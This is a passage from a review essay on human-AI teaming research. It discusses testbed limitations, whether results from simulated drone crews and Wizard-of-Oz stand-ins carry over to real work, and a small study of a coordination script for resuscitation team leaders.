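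Emergency services already hold exercises, so researchers could add an AI system to one without paying for the whole event. They could also introduce a planned failure, which would be unacceptable in a real emergency. But even a large exercise provides only one observation of the whole organisation, and the next may have a different disaster, different staff and different weather.

Unlike a flood, a military opponent may also try to deceive the team. The committee mentions that a small amount of tape on a road sign led a Tesla to travel at 85 miles per hour instead of 35. To study that kind of threat, a disaster exercise would need people assigned to mislead the AI.

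## What the testbeds cover, and whether their results carry over

Testbeds range from a model town to a cooking game, but the teams studied in them vary much less. Hyesun Chung, Xi Jessie Yang and colleagues reviewed the testbeds in the journal *Human Factors* in 2025. According to Michigan Engineering, they analysed 103 testbeds from 235 studies and classified each on ten attributes. Hughes and Habli used several of the same attributes, and some of the examples in the table are their categories.

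| Attribute | Examples |
|---|---|
| Team composition | One human and one agent; many of both |
| Task interdependence | Separate work that adds up; work in which everyone deals with everyone |
| Role structure | Members have different specialities; any member could do any part |
| Leadership structure | An outside manager; one permanent leader; leaders in turn; several at once |
| Leadership role assignment | A human leads; an agent leads; both do |
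| Communication structure | Through one central member; up and down a hierarchy; freely among all |
| Communication direction | Between humans and agents; among humans; among agents |
| Communication medium | Speech; typed messages |
| Physical distribution | Together; apart; some of each |
| Team life span | A single event; an indefinite period |

Of the 103 testbeds, 58 (56.3%) had one human and one agent, and only 8 (7.8%) had many of both. Humans led in most of the testbeds, and only two let either the human or the agent lead. The way members worked together stayed the same over time.

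These percentages count testbeds, so a game that appeared in one study counts as much as one that appeared in twenty, and they do not show what share of studies or participants involved pairs. But counting by testbed probably doesn't explain the pattern. Chung, Holder and colleagues, in *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming*, had found it earlier in 25 testbeds from 68 studies. Hughes and Habli counted experiments instead, and 34 of the papers they reviewed had one human and one AI. None had several of both. Humans managed others in 20 of the studies, and the AI did so in two.

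A hospital ward might have four staff and two AI programs, one that watches for infections and one that schedules scans. If the first program warns a nurse and the second sends the patient to another floor, somebody has to notice the conflict. A testbed with one human and one agent cannot produce this problem. Larger teams may also have advantages that pairs lack. *A Systematic Literature Review on Human-Agent Teaming with Insights into Multi-Agent Interactions* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that teams with one agent had weaker team processes than all-human teams and mixed performance, while teams with several agents were better at dividing tasks and managing workload.

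Researchers have also measured a narrow set of outcomes. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill summarises his and his colleagues' review of 76 studies, which predates today's language models. Of those studies, 70 measured performance, 39 workload and 24 trust, but only 15 measured coordination. Leaving out coordination is a serious omission, because a study that recorded only scores would have missed the programmed drone pilot's poor coordination.

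O'Neill describes this research as laboratory work with students who formed teams for the experiment and did simulated tasks with limited consequences. There were few field studies.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 104 studies published between 2015 and 2025, reports a shift since 2020 towards applied, high-stakes settings. Aviation and defence account for 12% of the studies, emergency response for 11% and healthcare for 9%. But the review classifies each study by its task setting or intended use, so a student flying a simulated drone could count towards aviation and defence. The review therefore shows that researchers now choose more serious subjects, but not that they have moved their studies out of the laboratory.

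A workplace can differ from a testbed in its AI, its people, the work, and how long the people and AI work together. Each difference could change a result, and the evidence about each is uneven.

### From a stand-in to a real AI

Cooke's group has used both a programmed pilot and a wizard in the drone task. Comparing those two experiments should be the best way to check whether results with a wizard predict results with a real program, but the experiments differ in too many other ways.

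| | Programmed pilot | Wizard |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 10 with the program and 20 with a human pilot | 22, all with the wizard |
| Missions | 5 in one session | 10 in two sessions, one or two weeks apart |
| Problems | Roadblocks and the program's own unplanned errors | Scheduled display faults and pilot failures, and one attack |
| Comparison group | Novice pilots and an experimenter | None |
| Main results | Scores, messages and roadblocks overcome | Faults overcome and trust |

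The wizard's crews overcame 64% of the pilot's failures, but the other experiment has no comparable figure because its crews faced different problems. The wizard experiment also had no crews with an ordinary human pilot, so it cannot show whether a wizard worsens coordination as much as the program did.

Even close agreement between the two would be weak evidence, because the wizard was imitating a program that researchers had already tested with people. To support the case for studying teams early, researchers would need to learn something from a stand-in first and then confirm it with a real program.

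The group's earlier experiment, in which some crews believed their human pilot was a program, comes closer to this. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reports preliminary observations that these crews ignored the supposed program and sent it terse messages. Crews with the real program also communicated sparsely.

However, the prediction looks less successful in the fuller analysis. *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, by Demir, McNeese and Cooke, describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which the other crews believed the pilot was a person at a remote location. The two kinds of crew did not differ reliably in coordination, so a developer relying on that analysis would have had little warning of the later problems. Testing with a human pilot also could not reveal that the program would sometimes stop interacting with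 its crew.

A clean comparison would randomly assign crews to the program or to a wizard imitating it, with the same missions, message templates and cover story. Researchers might accept the wizard as a good substitute if average scores differed by less than half a standard deviation. Even if there were no true difference, they would need about 70 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming this, or about 280 people with two participants per crew.

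Researchers could also check the imitation without crews by showing the wizard situations from the program's logs and counting how often the wizard sends the same message as the program at about the same time. This would show where the imitation is poor before anyone runs an experiment, though not how people react to the wizard. Kargarnovin and colleagues warn that uneven scripts and inconsistent behaviour can also change what participants report about an AI teammate.

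Results from the programmed pilot may not carry over to a language model, depending on what caused them. Any delay from the message templates should largely disappear. The harm from a pilot that shares information only when asked might remain, because a fluent model can do the same. Researchers would have to test this with the same missions and measures.

In *New Frontiers in Human-Agent Team Modeling and Evaluation* (2025), a panel of specialists took the more radical view that traditional ways of evaluating human-AI teams no longer capture how complex their interactions have become. This is probably too sweeping. A long conversation with a language model requires new measures, such as how well people detect mistakes that are stated confidently, but it still makes sense to record who had to ask for information and how long they waited.

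### From student volunteers to professionals

Professionals have knowledge and habits that students lack, and these can change a study's results. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which AI explanations helped novices but slowed experts. Researchers who tested only novices might have recommended explanations for everyone. The setting was a game, so the experts were not necessarily experienced professionals, but the result shows that skill can reverse the effect of a design choice.

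Professional experience could change the drone results in either direction. Military crews have standard ways of asking for and confirming information, so they might notice sooner that the pilot had not passed something on. They might also expect the pilot to volunteer information, and lose more time when it did not. The five expert crews in Cooke's earlier research don't resolve this, because everyone in them was human.

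The missing experiment would give students and professionals the same AI and missions. Researchers rarely have enough professionals for a large study, but even five crews would help. If all five recovered from a failure that most student crews did not, designers would know not to rely on the student result. If the professionals did about as well as the students, the comparison would be less informative, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only five crews.

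### From hours to months of working together

Each of the wizard's crews flew for less than seven hours in total. Someone who worked with an AI for an hour each working day would exceed that in the second week. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, divides the life of a team into four phases: forming the team, developing tasks and roles, developing the team, and improving it. It found that researchers often study one phase in isolation. A team that exists for an afternoon has little opportunity to reach the improvement phase.

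O'Neill similarly complains that researchers almost always measure trust, workload and coordination as if they were fixed, though all three can change as people work together. A single questionnaire after the last mission cannot distinguish a crew whose trust was steady from one whose trust collapsed and partly recovered.

Some experiments do follow changes over a short period. In a 2024 study that Kargarnovin and colleagues describe, people took advice from an AI whose accuracy fell and then returned to its earlier level. Trust dropped quickly and recovered only partly, so people still relied on the advice less than they had at first. If this happens at work, one bad week could affect how staff use a system long afterwards. But staff would have months of good advice in which to change their minds, and a short experiment cannot show whether they would.

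Longer use also raises problems that do not arise in a single session. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a Swedish healthcare study in which some people felt stuck and did not settle into a working relationship with the AI. Those who did settle emphasised that the user should lead and be able to personalise the system.

Results may also fail to carry over from one version of an AI to the next. Bansal and colleagues studied software updates in 2019 with CAJA, a game in which a person and an AI sort defective boxes from good ones. An update could make the AI more accurate but the team worse. Suppose a person has learned that the AI is unreliable on blue boxes and checks only those. If an update fixes that weakness but introduces a few mistakes on red boxes, the person will keep checking the blue ones and miss the new mistakes.

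The research still lacks a study that follows the same people and the same AI through months of work, including updates and changes of staff. Kargarnovin and colleagues also call for long-term studies in the places where people use these systems. A laboratory could begin by bringing crews back once a week for three months. This would cost far more than a single session, but it would show whether problems from the first day disappear with practice.

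Some jobs are done by short-lived teams. A hospital resuscitation team forms when a patient's heart stops, and its members may never have worked together before. A short experiment with strangers suits such a team fairly well. But a doctor who joins many of these teams might work with the same AI dozens of times and gain experience with it.

### From a synthetic task to real work

Participants in a testbed know that nobody will be hurt if they fail. In one game-based study that Kargarnovin and colleagues describe, people and an AI often misunderstood each other, but the people stayed calm and accepted that both sides had made mistakes. They might be less forgiving if a misunderstanding delayed a patient's treatment, but the game can't be used to test this because mistakes in it had no serious consequences.

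Results that recur in quite different tasks might also hold in real work. In the drone task, crews with the program coordinated worse than ordinary crews but scored about as well. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2024 engineering and design study. Teams of people and AI did not necessarily perform worse than all-human teams when conditions changed, but their members thought the communication was poorer and the team less cohesive. In a card game study, players preferred the AI partner that was easier to coordinate with, although performance did not differ meaningfully between partners.

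These studies measured different things, so they are not exact replications of one another. But together they make it more likely that people can reach a similar score with an AI while finding it a worse teammate. The review by Yu and colleagues, which found weaker team processes and mixed performance, is consistent with this. It is not fully independent confirmation, because reviews in this field often include the same experiments. O'Neill's summary, for instance, also draws on the drone-crew experiments.

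Researchers may also cite a result in a new field without testing it there. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* draws on research with remotely piloted aircraft to describe how human-AI teams struggle with unexpected events. The comparison is reasonable because ships and drones both have remote operators. But a ship may take many minutes to get into difficulty, which would give its crew time to request information that a drone crew needed at once. Researchers would have to run the experiment with a maritime task to see whether the slower pace removes the problem.

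Researchers most need the same measurement taken in a testbed and on the job. If crews that volunteer information in a simulation also do so at work, the testbed is useful for selecting or training crews. If a change to the AI improves coordination in both places, the testbed is also useful for designing the AI. The second result matters more here, but it is harder to get because it requires changing a system that people already depend on.

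### A coordination script for resuscitation teams

The best evidence that a method can carry over from the drone task to a different setting comes from hospital teams that treat cardiac arrest. Cooke describes the method as an adaptation of the script that an experimenter followed when acting as the drone's pilot. *Training the Code Team Leader as a Forcing Function* (Hinski, 2017) gives a more complicated account of its origins.

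Hinski first studied recordings of mock emergencies at the Mayo Clinic Hospital in Phoenix. She developed a score that starts at 100 and subtracts points for errors in leadership, role clarity, workflow and communication. She then drafted a script based on how people communicated in the four best of eight emergencies, and two experienced clinicians revised it. She credits the script's if-then form to *Synthetic Teammate Communication and Coordination With Humans* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2015), a study of the programmed drone pilot.

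The script tells the team's leader to ask for important information or actions that are overdue. Hinski expected this to train the rest of the team as well, because once the leader had asked a nurse for the history, the nurse would volunteer it next time. This would let a hospital train one person instead of gathering a whole team whose members change constantly.

She recruited ten people to lead mock emergencies, but two had to leave to care for patients, leaving four trained leaders and four untrained ones. Each group had three doctors, and the fourth leader was a nurse practitioner in the trained group and a physician assistant in the untrained group. The trained leaders received the script by email the day before and a short version on the day. They studied it for between five minutes and about an hour, so only two of them fit descriptions of the training as five to ten minutes long.

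Each leader ran one eight-minute emergency in a simulation laboratory. The other four team members were the same people every time and did not know the purpose of the research.

| Type of error | Untrained leaders | Trained leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 8 | 4 |
| Role clarity | 0 | 0 |
| Workflow and coordination | 6 | 4 |
| Communication | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 14 |

Trained leaders made an average of 3.5 errors per emergency, compared with 6.25 for untrained leaders. The dissertation gives the trained leaders' total as 12 errors, but the individual counts add up to 14, which matches the average of 3.5. The difference between the groups is large, but with only eight emergencies it could be due to chance (p = 0.06). A 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from almost six fewer errors per emergency with training to slightly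 more.

The result is also weaker for the outcome that matters most to a patient, how soon the first shock is delivered. Three of the four untrained leaders delivered it after the two-minute limit, and so did two of the four trained leaders.

The order of the sessions complicates the comparison further. The untrained leaders made 9, 7, 5 and 4 errors, in the order they took part, while the trained leaders made 3, 3, 3 and 5. In the first four sessions, the untrained leaders averaged 8 errors and the trained leaders 3. In the last four, the averages were 4.5 and 4.

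The shared team members may explain this. They had more practice by the later sessions, and the last two untrained leaders ran scenarios that the rest of the team had already seen. The trained leaders may also have taught them to volunteer information, as Hinski hoped, which would have helped the untrained leaders who followed. In that case, the totals understate the benefit of the script. But each half had only two leaders of each kind, so differences between individual leaders could also produce this pattern. Separate teams for trained and untrained leaders would avoid the problem of shared members.

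The study partly tests whether the method carries over from student volunteers to professionals, because clinicians used the script in a version of their own job. It doesn't test whether results with a stand-in carry over to a real AI, because every team member was human. It also didn't include real patients, so the method moved only from one simulation to another.

Hinski's earlier recordings suggest how much the setting can matter. The eight mock emergencies she used to develop the script averaged 16 errors each, while even the untrained leaders in her experiment averaged 6.25. The people and scenarios also differed, so the setting may not be the whole cause. But the experiment took place at a scheduled time with the same experienced staff in every session, advantages that a real emergency would lack, and nobody made an error in role clarity. A hospital could test the script in real emergencies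 by comparing the time to the first shock before and after training its leaders.
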